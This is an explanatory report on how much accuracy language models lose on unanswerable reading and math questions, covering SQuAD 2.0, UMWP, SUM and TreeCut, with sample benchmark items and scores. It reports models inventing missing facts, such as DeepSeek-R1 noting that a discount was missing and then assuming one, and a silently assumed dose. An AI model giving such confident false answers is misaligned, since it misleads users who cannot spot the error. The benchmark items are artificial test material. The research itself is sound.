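# How much accuracy language models lose on unanswerable reading and word-problem questions, and why

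## What makes a question unanswerable

People often use language models to answer questions about a text they supply, such as a contract or a homework exercise. A question is unanswerable when the text does not contain enough information to settle it. The model should then point out the gap, but models frequently fill it with something plausible. Researchers study this failure with tests that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, and many models score much lower on the unanswerable ones. Two common forms of the test are reading comprehension and mathematical word problems.

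*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a large set of reading questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Crowdworkers wrote some of the questions to have no answer. In one example, a paragraph from the article on the Endangered Species Act lists a bird conservation act of 1929, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph gives the treaty's date and purpose but not its name, and a correct reply points that out. The tempting wrong answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", a law named a few words later. A model may have seen the treaty's actual name in training, but giving it would still score zero, because on these questions SQuAD 2.0 gives a point only for declining to answer.

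In one word problem, reproduced in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Kyle pays $19.50 for last year's best-seller after a 25% discount, and the solver has to find the original price. Kyle paid three quarters of it, so 0.75P = 19.50 and P = $26. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted the discount and left the rest unchanged, so the original price can no longer be determined. A correct reply either explains that the price depends on the missing discount or asks for the discount. OpenAI's GPT-4o did both. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, produced more than thirty paragraphs of working and wrote several times that the discount was missing, then assumed 25% and answered $26, which is the answer to the original problem. The model may have guessed 25% because it is a common discount, or it may have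 memorized the original problem, which is a published exercise.

Fan and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let P be the set of premises, Q the question, and F(P, Q) the set of answers that follow logically from P and resolve Q. Deleting a premise Pᵢ creates a missing-premise problem if

$$|F(P,Q)| = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad |F(P \setminus \{P_i\},\,Q)| \neq 1.$$

Removing a premise never makes more things follow, so a question that becomes unanswerable this way has many possible answers, none of which follows from the remaining premises. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) gives an example. Olivia answers all ten questions in a contest that awards 5 points for a right answer and takes off 2 for a wrong one, and she scores 29. If c is the number she got right, 5c − 2(10 − c) = 29, so c = 7. Without the two point values, 7 is still possible, but so is 3, if a right answer earns 12 points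 and a wrong one loses 1. A model given the problem without the point values made up its own and returned a number.

A question can also be unanswerable because the text contradicts its premise. Another SQuAD 2.0 question on the conservation paragraph asks which laws faced significant opposition, but according to the paragraph there was little. A question is therefore answerable if the supplied text determines its answer, and unanswerable if it doesn't because a needed fact is missing or contradicted.

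### Abstention and the drop

The correct response to an unanswerable question is an abstention, which is a reply that declines to give a definite answer and says or implies that the text does not settle the matter. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives "Information missing" and "Unable to answer" as ideal replies. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also accepts replies that express uncertainty or answer only part of the question. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats abstention as a matter of degree, and places replies that decline but then offer a guess between abstaining and answering. How a grader classifies such replies affects the score.

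Answerable accuracy is the percentage of answerable questions that a model answers correctly. Unanswerable accuracy is the percentage of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. The drop is answerable accuracy minus unanswerable accuracy, in percentage points.

Suppose a test has 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions. The model answers 450 of the answerable ones correctly (90%) and abstains on 300 of the unanswerable ones (60%), so its accuracy is 30 points lower on the unanswerable questions. On the remaining 200 unanswerable questions, it gives false answers, meaning definite answers to questions that the text does not settle. The 50 answerable questions it misses may include some false abstentions, where it declines to answer although the text contains the answer.

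The overall score in this example is 750 out of 1,000, or 75%. A model that scored 75% on each half would have the same overall score but no drop, so the overall score alone is of little use here. A small drop doesn't guarantee that a model is good either. A program that abstained on every question would score 0% on answerable questions and 100% on unanswerable ones, a drop of −100 points. Rajpurkar and colleagues calculate that it would still score 48.9 on the mixed SQuAD 2.0 test.

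It is not obvious that models should be less accurate on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) separately counts the two ways a model can fail an answerable question: it abstains, or it gives an answer that does not match the expected one. A model can fail an unanswerable question only by answering it. It does not have to find the right phrase or do any arithmetic, only recognise that the question cannot be answered and decline. If models still do worse on these questions, the cause must be something other than the amount of work required.

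A false answer can look just like a true one to the user. DeepSeek-R1's $26 came with the equation 0.75P = 19.50, exactly as a correct solution to the original problem would. Kirichenko and colleagues give a more dangerous example, in which a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model that silently assumed 20 kg would answer 100 mg, four times the right dose for a 5 kg dog. Some evidence suggests that people are poor at catching such errors unaided. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people who saw answers with the models' explanations overestimated how often the answers were right, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when accuracy stayed the same. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong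 and colleagues, 2026), people who got no feedback went along with a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and with a consistently right one 38% of the time. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. Neither study used unanswerable questions, and Jones and colleagues had instructed their assistant to argue for the wrong answer, so the figures do not apply directly here. But people who ask a model about a document usually get no feedback either.

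### Missing information and its neighbours

This report covers questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Researchers often group these with other kinds of questions under "unanswerable" or "abstention", and a model's score on one kind may be a poor predictor of its score on another.

Questions about facts that nobody knows are a related but separate category. No document records how many ants were alive on the day of the 1937 treaty, so a longer paragraph would not help. Kirichenko and colleagues separate the two categories by whether more detail would make the question answerable. It would if the context is underspecified, but not if the answer is unknown. One extra sentence would make both the treaty question and the Kyle problem answerable. A question is also not unanswerable just because a model lacks the knowledge to answer it. If a model cannot recall the capital of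 Burkina Faso, the defect lies in the model.

Some questions are unanswerable because they rest on a false premise. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" in its grading instructions, which allow a model either to decline or to point out the mistaken assumption and answer a corrected version of the question. A reply can therefore contain a definite answer and still pass, which makes the scores hard to compare with those for missing information. The categories also overlap. The question about laws that faced opposition assumes something untrue too, but a reader needs the paragraph to know that, whereas the leopard question can be rejected without reading a passage.

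*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) treats questions that break a formal rule as a further class. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, so a model that answers 0 is wrong even though the question lacks no information. Du and Hu argue against merging such questions with those that have false premises or whose answers are absent from a passage, because researchers establish the correct response differently in each case and models react differently when researchers alter their internal states. Sun and colleagues count a word problem as unanswerable if it has no solution or more than one, and their examples include fitting triangles of zero height into a square. Some published scores for "unanswerable" word problems therefore cover more than missing information.

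Of the behaviours related to abstention, refusing a harmful request is the most likely to be confused with it, because the wording can be so similar. Wen and colleagues include such refusals in their definition of abstention, while Kirichenko and colleagues leave them out. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) says that a model refuses for safety even when it is able to comply, and abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. Lim and colleagues also compared the two behaviours in three models by adding a fixed pattern for each to the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. One test question asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. With the abstention pattern, a model from Meta's Llama family replied that there was no record of such a person.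 With the refusal pattern, it replied that it could not provide information on that. The two behaviours are still connected, since subtracting the abstention pattern made the models comply with between 72% and 100% of harmful requests in a test set. It is still right to separate them when measuring the accuracy drop, because a model that strictly refuses dangerous requests may still try to solve a word problem that is missing a discount.

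### Kinds of system and kinds of test

The oldest systems in this literature answer by picking a span, a run of consecutive words in the passage, rather than writing their own text. They predict where the answer starts and where it ends. BiDAF and the readers that researchers built on the language model BERT work this way. Every question in the original SQuAD had an answer, so such a reader only had to choose the span that seemed most related to the question. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues used versions that also estimate the probability that the question has no answer, and abstain when this passes a threshold. How often these systems abstain therefore depends partly on the threshold the researchers set.

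Chat models such as GPT-4o write free text. They can paraphrase an answer, ask for the missing number, or hedge for a paragraph before giving an answer. Unless the instruction asks for a fixed phrase or symbol to mark abstentions, the grader has to recognise them from the wording.

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before the final answer. This working also creates a new way to fail. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models mathematics problems with no determinate answer. In some replies the model properly abstained. In others it invented the information it needed, such as a $9.99 handling charge that was not in a problem about buying an appliance. In the rest it kept returning to the difficulty until it hit its limit of 10,000 tokens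 (words or pieces of words) without reaching a conclusion. These unfinished replies lower unanswerable accuracy even though they are neither false answers nor abstentions.

How researchers prepare a model matters as much as what kind of model it is. In a zero-shot test, the model gets an instruction and the question, without worked examples or further training on the task. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a particular task, here perhaps thousands of passages with questions, some of which have "no answer" as the correct output. A fine-tuned model has therefore been trained to abstain in the test's own format, while a zero-shot model relies on the instruction alone. Sekharan and colleagues tested the same models both ways and got very different scores, so a drop reported for "Llama" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model was fine-tuned.

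Fine-tuning of this kind is easiest with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download and adapt. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy report on such models, treats this freedom as a source of both opportunity and risk. Open weights help research on unanswerable questions because outsiders can read and alter the model's activations, as Lim and colleagues did. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so they usually have to work from its replies.

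## Writing unanswerable questions about a passage

Measuring the drop in accuracy on reading comprehension requires both answerable and unanswerable questions. Answerable ones are plentiful, since the original SQuAD alone has about 100,000. Researchers usually have to make the unanswerable ones themselves, and their method greatly affects how hard the questions are.

*A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (Gautam, Zhang and Klakow, 2023) uses a passage about Bermuda, whose only indigenous mammals are five species of bats that also live in the eastern United States. The answer to "What are the only native mammals found in Bermuda?" is bats. The easiest way to make this question unanswerable is to pair it with a different passage. If the new passage is about football, nothing in it looks like an answer, so a model can tell that the question is unanswerable almost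 without reading the passage. Removing the passage also works, though a model may have learned in training that Bermuda has bats. A program can instead edit the question by replacing a word with its opposite ("the only foreign mammals") or a name with another name from the passage ("found in United States"). Either edit leaves bats in the passage as a plausible wrong answer.

A person can also write a new unanswerable question. One crowdworker wrote "What is one of five indigenous mammals of Bermuda?", presumably because the passage does not name the species. "A bat" seems a fair answer, so the question's "unanswerable" label is debatable.

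### The making of SQuAD 2.0

Rajpurkar and colleagues thought that the unanswerable questions in existing datasets were too easy to spot. In one dataset, 65% of these questions came with a passage that contained no answer of the right type. They required their own unanswerable questions to be relevant to the paragraph, because otherwise a system could tell them from answerable ones by counting the words that question and paragraph share. They also required the paragraph to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asks for. If the paragraph mentions no company, for example, a system can dismiss "What company was founded in 1992?" without much reading.

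Later evidence supports the first requirement. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) fine-tuned BERT separately on five reading datasets. The more words an unanswerable question shared with its passage, the fewer of the resulting models recognised it as unanswerable.

The crowdworkers received a whole Wikipedia article from SQuAD 1.1, the version without unanswerable questions. For each paragraph, they wrote up to five questions that it could not answer and highlighted a tempting wrong answer to each. They could see the existing answerable questions and adapt them. The tutorial's example changed a question about how the United Nations Development Programme defines decentralization to ask how the local government defines it. The paragraph mentions local government but gives only the UN programme's definition, which is the tempting wrong answer.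 Workers earned $10.50 an hour, with a suggested seven minutes per paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues discarded the questions of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer on an article, since people who misunderstood the task tended to give up early.

This produced 53,775 unanswerable questions. They make up a third of the training set and about half of the development and test sets. Rajpurkar and colleagues then read 100 from the development set and sorted them by type:

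| Type | What the passage contains | Question | Number in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Several hospital pharmacies decided to outsource risky preparations | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" | 9 |
| Antonym | The dinosaurs' extinction let the rainforest spread | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" | 20 |
| Entity swap | A sea-level projection from the Third Assessment Report | (asks for the fourth report's projection instead) | 21 |
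| Mutual exclusion | BSkyB waived a charge for subscribers with two or more premium channels | "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" | 15 |
| Impossible condition | Union forces returned to Jacksonville after a battle and held it for the rest of the war | "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" | 4 |
| Other neutral | A 2011 study blamed a variant of *Y. pestis* for the Black Death | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" | 24 |
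| Answerable | The paragraph does contain an answer | (label error) | 7 |

Half of the sample consists of negations, antonyms and entity swaps, which a program could imitate. Most of the rest would need a writer who understood the passage.

Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, argues that every type of question in this list, except the label errors, has a false premise. That fits the Jacksonville question, because Union forces never left for good. It doesn't seem right for the *Y. pestis* question, since somebody did discover the bacterium and the passage leaves out who. SQuAD 2.0 therefore mixes questions whose answers are missing from the passage with questions whose premises the passage contradicts, and a single score covers both.

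Davis also points out that the dataset leaves out questions whose answers aren't in the passage but that many readers could supply. For example, many Americans who read that Union forces fought at Olustee could name the war, although the passage doesn't. It is unclear whether such a question counts as answerable, and Davis suspects that annotators would disagree.

### What the first readers scored

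Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three reading systems and scored them with F1, which on answerable questions gives partial credit for words shared with a reference answer. The best system, DocQA with ELMo (a set of pre-trained word representations), scored 85.8 when trained and tested on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3 when trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0. People scored 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0, based on a majority vote among an average of 4.8 answers per question, so one person alone would probably do somewhat worse.

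The system could abstain, so being forced to answer does not explain the result. It had trained on more than 43,000 unanswerable questions, and the researchers had picked the abstention threshold that gave the best F1 on the development set.

The 66.3 averages over both answerable and unanswerable questions, so the fall from 85.8 to 66.3 is not the drop as this report defines it. If the system still scored 85.8 on the answerable questions, it scored about 46 on the unanswerable ones. In practice, a system that can abstain will wrongly abstain on some answerable questions, which would put its score on those below 85.8 and its score on the unanswerable ones above 46.

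The same experiment included two sets of unanswerable questions that were easier to produce. For the first, the researchers paired SQuAD questions with other paragraphs from the same article that shared many of their words. For the second, a program swapped names, numbers and antonyms in the questions. The researchers retrained the systems on each set before testing them. The best F1 was 83.0 with mismatched paragraphs and 89.6 with the program's edits. On the SQuAD 2.0 development set, which uses crowdworkers' questions, it was 67.6, or 15.4 and 22.0 points lower. Many of the crowdworkers' questions are also small edits, but Rajpurkar and colleagues describe the program's questions as not very diverse, and a system that trains on thousands of them may learn to spot the edits.

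The planted wrong answers seem to have misled both the best system and people. When the system gave a false answer, it exactly matched the planted one 54.9% of the time. The same was true of 46.4% of people's false answers. This doesn't prove that the planted answers caused the mistakes, since a paragraph may contain only one span of the right type, and then any sensible wrong guess will match it.

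### Harder mismatches, missing passages and automatic edits

A mismatched passage can make a hard unanswerable question if researchers choose it carefully. For *AGent*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) paired each SQuAD 1.1 question with ten related paragraphs, excluding its own, which gave about 975,000 pairs. They kept only pairs that at least two of six fine-tuned models treated as answerable, then filtered out those that probably were answerable, leaving about 50,000. In one, the question asks for an algorithm that conveniently tests whether large numbers are prime. The new paragraph describes trial division but doesn't indicate whether it is convenient for large numbers.

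Models fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 averaged 49.4 on these questions, against 79.2 on SQuAD 2.0's own unanswerable ones. However, Tran and colleagues tested the same six model designs they had used to select the questions. The set therefore consists of questions that such models tend to get wrong, and a different kind of model might score much higher.

Removing the passage has a less predictable effect on abstention than replacing it with a random one. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, gave six language models SQuAD 2.0 questions with the original passage, no passage, or a random one. On questions that the original passage answers, GPT-4o abstained 5% of the time with that passage, 40% with none and 100% with a random one. For a small model from Mistral, the figures were 1%, 13% and 84%. Google's Flan-T5 was the exception,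 abstaining 96% of the time with no passage.

Models can answer some of these questions from memory, such as which German poet was descended from Huguenots or what pumps industrial boilers typically use. A model apparently treats a question as a reading task when it comes with a passage, even an obviously irrelevant one, and as a quiz question when it comes alone. For example, "What is a manual application of mathematical steps?" is unanswerable from its SQuAD 2.0 paragraph. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 abstained when given that paragraph or a random one, but replied "Calculation" when given no passage.

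That reply may not have been a mistake. Models were instructed to reply "Unanswerable" when they were not sure, and a model may well be sure about boiler pumps. A test with missing passages therefore measures how readily a model answers from memory as well as whether it detects that the passage is missing.

Automatic edits sometimes have the opposite problem of leaving the question answerable. Gautam and colleagues wrote a program that replaces one word in a question with its antonym, or one name with another of the same type from the passage. It turned "Chopin's father married who?" into "Chopin's mother married who?", but the passage's sentence about their marriage answers both. It also changed a question about when a video game came out in North America to ask about Japan, although the passage gives the Japanese release as the following month.

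Three annotators judged questions from several sources about 100 SQuAD 2.0 paragraphs. They rated 78% of the program's questions unanswerable, compared with 83% of the crowdworkers' questions. The figure was only 56% for a trained question generator from *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2019). For the Bermuda passage, it produced "what is the only native mammals found in bermuda?", which is the original question with a grammatical error. Another generator's questions were rated unanswerable 91% of the time, but largely because they were gibberish.

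### What label errors do to the score

Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 questions labeled unanswerable and found that seven had an answer in the paragraph. A perfect reader would give those answers and score zero on those questions. If that rate holds for the whole set, a perfect reader would score 93% on unanswerable questions. These make up 48.9% of the test set, so the reader's best possible overall score is 100 − 0.07 × 48.9 = 96.6. If it got every answerable question right, its accuracy would still be 7 points lower on the unanswerable ones, entirely because of wrong labels.

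For an imperfect model, let *e* be the share of wrong labels, *a* the rate at which the model abstains on questions that really are unanswerable, and *b* the rate at which it abstains on the mislabelled ones. Then

$$\text{measured unanswerable accuracy} = (1-e)\,a + e\,b,$$

which is *e*(*a* − *b*) below the true rate. With *e* = 7%, *a* = 80% and *b* = 5%, the measured figure is 74.75%, and the drop looks 5.25 points larger than it is. A model that rarely abstains loses almost nothing this way, so label errors mostly penalise good models.

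The 7% is a rough estimate. It comes from a sample of 100, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 14%. The ratings that Gautam and colleagues collected imply a rate of about 17%, but their annotators agreed only moderately well. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, examined SQuAD questions that their classifier had got wrong, where label errors should be unusually common. They judged the label to be wrong for 3 of 25 unanswerable questions and 5 of 25 answerable ones. These samples are small, but the results fit the lower estimates better.

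More recently, Sekharan and colleagues used a language model to judge false answers that two other models gave to SQuAD 2.0 questions. The judge saw the passage, question and answer but not the label. It accepted 385 of the 426 false answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 517 of the 564 from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the judge was always right, at least 7.7% of the 5,010 unanswerable questions have wrong labels based on Claude's answers, and at least 10.3% based on Gemini's. These rates are close to what Rajpurkar and colleagues found by hand. But the judge may have made the same mistake as the models, accepting answers that are plausible but wrong. Sekharan and colleagues do not treat its verdicts as proof of label errors, which would require someone to reread the cases.

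They also fine-tuned a Llama model that abstained on 94.6% of the same questions, slightly more than the supposed 93% limit. Either fewer than 7% of the labels are wrong, or the model has learned to abstain on questions the crowdworkers meant to be unanswerable, even if the paragraph contains an answer.

Some questions are flawed even though their labels are correct. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives the example "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowdworker made by changing "is" to "isn't". Abstaining is still the right response, but a model can earn the point by noticing that the question is nonsense, without checking the passage.

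### Whether training carries over

A model that does well after training on SQuAD 2.0 may have learned to check whether a passage supports an answer, or only what the crowdworkers' questions look like. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested this with much simpler material, giving a single sentence and then asking where or when an event happened. The sentence "John was born in New York" doesn't answer "Where did John marry?", but it names a place that could mislead the model. "When was John born?" should be easier to recognize as unanswerable, since the sentence contains no date.

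A BERT reader trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 78.4 F1 on that dataset's unanswerable questions. On the new unanswerable questions, it scored 20.8 when the sentence contained a tempting wrong answer and only 28.5 when it didn't. Its score on answerable questions also fell, from 83.5 to 62.4, so unfamiliar material explains part of the loss. But the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions grew from 5 points to 42 with a tempting wrong answer and 34 without one.

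Training the model first on sentence pairs helped more. The second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The model then scored 75.6 on questions without a misleading candidate and 46.4 on those with one. When Sulem and colleagues merged the "neither" pairs with those where the second sentence follows, the scores were only 47.2 and 26.0. The improvement seems to depend on explicit examples of text that neither supports nor contradicts a claim.

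Tran and colleagues tested transfer in both directions. The table gives the six readers' average F1 on unanswerable questions. HotpotQA questions require information from several paragraphs, and here they are paired with random distractor paragraphs. Natural Questions pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia pages.

| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | Re-matched SQuAD | HotpotQA, random distractors | Natural Questions |
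|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 79.2 | 49.4 | 86.3 | 60.6 |
| Re-matched SQuAD | 29.6 | 81.4 | 90.0 | 78.7 |

Each group did well on its own kind of question and badly on the other SQuAD set. The high HotpotQA scores may just reflect frequent abstention, since the readers trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored only 51.1 on HotpotQA's answerable questions.

Training on questions with the passage deleted carries over better, at least for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on SQuAD 2.0 questions, either keeping or deleting the passages of the unanswerable ones, and tested both on questions with their passages. They measured how often a probe ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one. Deleting the passages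 in training lowered this from 94.7% to 92.3% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models and from 93.4% to 90.4% for one of Google's Gemma models. These losses are small compared with those of the fine-tuned readers.

### What to check in a question set

Anyone using a set of unanswerable questions should read a sample first, preferably with a second person. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) sorted real unanswerable searches by cause and reports agreement on only about 70% of them before the confusing cases were discussed, and on more than 90% afterwards. If the error rate is around 7%, a sample of 400 estimates it to within about 2.5 percentage points.

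The answerable questions need the same check. Researchers often shorten the pages in Natural Questions to a single paragraph, which can remove context needed to answer the question. For example, one question asks who dies in *The Lost City of Z*, but its paragraph describes a death at the Battle of the Somme without naming the film. A model could reasonably abstain, but it would be marked wrong. Tran and colleagues found that most of the answerable questions their readers rejected had this problem.

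It also helps to test how well a system can score without understanding the passage. Sen and Saffari found that 85% of SQuAD 2.0 training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable, so a fine-tuned model can score well by reacting to those words. In RepLiQA, a newer set of questions about invented documents, Zhang and colleagues could predict the labels almost perfectly from the questions alone.

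If a model helped select the questions, the test should include models of a different design. If models can answer many of the questions without the passage, the instruction has to make clear whether they may use what they already know.

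## Making word problems that cannot be solved

Arithmetic can show whether a word problem is solvable, while readers may disagree about whether a passage answers a question. To make an unsolvable problem, researchers usually start with a solvable one and change one thing.

In one problem from GSM8K, OpenAI's collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, Misha picks out 4 blouses from the 30%-off rack, each with a regular price of $20. The solver has to find the total cost, which is 4 × $20 × 0.7 = $56. In *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) made the problem unsolvable by leaving out the number of blouses. The table shows this change and some other ways to break the same problem.

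| Change | New wording | Why no single answer remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a quantity | "Misha picks out blouses" | Each costs $14, so the total is $14 for one, $28 for two, and so on |
| Make a quantity vague | "more than 4 blouses" | The total is $70 for five and $84 for six |
| Add a contradiction | "4 blouses", but a later sentence mentions all 6 of her blouses | One sentence gives $56 and the other $84 |
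| Add an impossible condition | "−4 blouses" | The formula gives −$56, but nobody can pick out −4 blouses |
| Ask about another object | "the total cost of the discounted skirts" | The text has no information about skirts |
| Remove the question | "How much?" | $14 per blouse, $24 saved and $56 in total all fit |

When a problem contradicts itself, no answer fits the whole text, so the best reply points out the contradiction instead of asking for a number, as it would if a quantity were missing or vague.

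### Problems that people or models have edited

To build UMWP (Unanswerable Math Word Problem), Sun and colleagues took 2,600 solvable problems from four published sets, 1,700 of them from GSM8K, and had two annotators rewrite them. A rewritten problem went into the set only if all three volunteers who judged it called it unanswerable. Of the unanswerable problems, 49% have vague quantities, 32% have missing quantities, 11% have impossible conditions, 5% have no question and 4% ask about an unrelated object. The vague quantities are often much like missing ones. In one problem, Jack receives "some" emails in the morning, 5 in the afternoon and 8 in the evening, and the solver has to say how many more he received in the afternoon and evening than in the morning, which is 13 minus an unknown number.

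Even with three reviewers, some of the problems are odd. In one that is supposed to lack only a question, a baker made 13 cakes and "sold 91 of them". *When Not to Answer* (Saadat, Sogir and colleagues, 2024) reproduces another, in which Paige has 43 math and 12 science problems for homework and finishes 44 of them at school. The question is how many she "had to do for math homework". Of the 11 problems left, anywhere from none to all could be math. GPT-4 treated them all as math and answered 11. But a literal reader could answer 43, since Paige had 43 math problems for homework.

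For the first version of their Unreasonable Math Problems set, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 problems from GSM8K, each with a rule for making it unreasonable. The rules covered missing information, illogical scenarios, false assumptions, misused units and contradictory conditions. A program compared each new problem with the original and rejected those that had changed too much. People reviewed the rest, because GPT-4's drafts often made the flaw obvious with phrases such as "-3 people" or "x apples". This produced 150 pairs of original and altered problems. In one original, 80 of the 240 Asian runners in a race are Japanese and the rest are Chinese. The Chinese team has 60 boys, and the task is to find the number of girls. In the altered version, another 120 of the 240 runners are South Korean, which leaves only 40 Chinese runners, fewer than the number of boys.

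The set has since grown to 1,129 pairs. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) made these with DeepSeek-R1 from GSM8K and three sources of harder problems, as described in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*. Only about 12% of the new problems lack information, based on the figures for each source. (The paper gives a total of 8.1%, apparently because it averages the four sources without weighting them by size.) About two thirds contain a false assumption or a contradiction, so the overall score mostly reflects how well a model spots those.

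Competition problems are harder to edit and much harder to check. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) created SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math) by having OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems from a collection of about 40,000, many of them from mathematics contests. Their five criteria follow UMWP's categories: a deleted fact, an ambiguous fact, an unrealistic condition, an unrelated object or a deleted question. They told o3-mini to try to solve its own version, change it again if it succeeded, and avoid giveaway words such as "unknown" and "missing". It could decline if a problem had no sensible edit.

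An example in the instructions concerns Suzanne, who runs a 5-kilometer race for charity. Her parents give $10 for the first kilometer and double the amount for each further one, for a total of $310. Without the distance, the total could be $150 for four kilometers or $630 for six. Seeing that a contest problem has become unsolvable takes more work. In one, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them, and the rest average 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. If the problem no longer says that the integers start with 1, 7 is still possible (with integers from 1 to 69), but so are 21 (from 18 to 52) and 37 (from 27 to 44).

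Song and colleagues didn't trust crowdworkers to judge such problems, so two of them reviewed 300 samples themselves. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's edits correct, against 66.78% for GPT-4o, which often produced problems that were still solvable or trivially broken. The two reviewers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.519 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). All 246 problems in SUM's test set passed a human check, but about one in eight of the unchecked edits is probably faulty.

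### TreeCut: an edit with a proof

Ouyang (2025), in *TREECUT*, generates problems from scratch, in a way that guarantees that the unsolvable ones really are unsolvable. Each problem is about the prices of food items, which form a tree. The root of the tree stands for what the text gives outright. Every other node is a price, and every edge is a relation that the text states. To find a price, the solver follows the path from the root to that item. The algorithm works as follows:

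1. Choose the number of prices, *n*, and the number of steps from the root to the target, *d*. Give each price a random whole number of dollars from 5 to 15.
2. Link the first *d* prices into a chain, root–*x*₁–*x*₂–…–*x*_d. The last one is the target.
3. Attach each remaining price to a random node. These side branches are not needed for the answer.
4. For an unsolvable problem, choose a distance *c* from 1 to *d* − 1 and delete the edge between *x*_{d−c−1} and *x*_{d−c}, where *x*₀ is the root.
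5. For each remaining edge between two prices, draw two multipliers from −3 to 3, excluding zero, and calculate the equation *ax*ᵢ + *bx*ⱼ = *k* from the hidden prices. An edge from the root simply states a price.
6. Put the equations in the chosen order, turn them into sentences with templates, and ask for the target price.

Ouyang gives an example with four prices, in which the target is a BLT sandwich three steps from the root:

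| Edge | Sentence | Price it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Root to burger | A burger costs $14 | Burger: $14 |
| Burger to egg | 3 scrambled eggs cost $4 less than 2 burgers | Egg: (28 − 4) / 3 = $8 |
| Egg to BLT | A BLT sandwich costs $13 less than 3 scrambled eggs | BLT: 24 − 13 = $11 |
| Burger to pie | 3 pies cost $12 less than 3 burgers | Pie: (42 − 12) / 3 = $10 |

Deleting the second sentence removes the edge between burger and egg. The only remaining fact about the sandwich is that it costs $13 less than three eggs. The sandwich still costs $11 if an egg costs $8, but it costs $5 if an egg costs $6, and $14 if an egg costs $9. The prices of burgers and pies don't help determine which is right. Deleting the sentence about pies instead would not change the answer, because that edge is not on the path to the sandwich.

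The same reasoning works for any tree. After the cut, the target belongs to a piece with *m* prices, only *m* − 1 equations, and no link to the root. For any value of the target, the equations give the other prices in the piece one after another, and the equations can't conflict because a tree has no loops. Requiring positive prices doesn't make the problem solvable, because the hidden prices are all positive and stay positive after a small enough change to the target.

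Ouyang tested six models, telling each to reply "unknown" if a problem's conditions were insufficient to solve it. In each row below, the unsolvable columns are based on 500 problems and the solvable columns on 100.

| Steps to target | GPT-4o: false answers | GPT-4o: solvable problems correct | o3-mini: false answers | o3-mini: solvable problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0% | 99% | 44.0% | 100% |
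| 4 | 18.0% | 94% | 25.2% | 100% |
| 6 | 47.4% | 85% | 19.2% | 100% |
| 8 | 64.0% | 84% | 25.6% | 100% |

The worst false-answer rates were therefore 64% for GPT-4o and 44% for o3-mini. The often-quoted 61% and 42% come from an earlier version, in which Ouyang used 100 problems per setting. At eight steps, GPT-4o's drop was 84 − 36 = 48 points. The rates may include a few replies that were not false answers, because any reply without "unknown" after the last use of the word "answer" was counted as false, even if unfinished.

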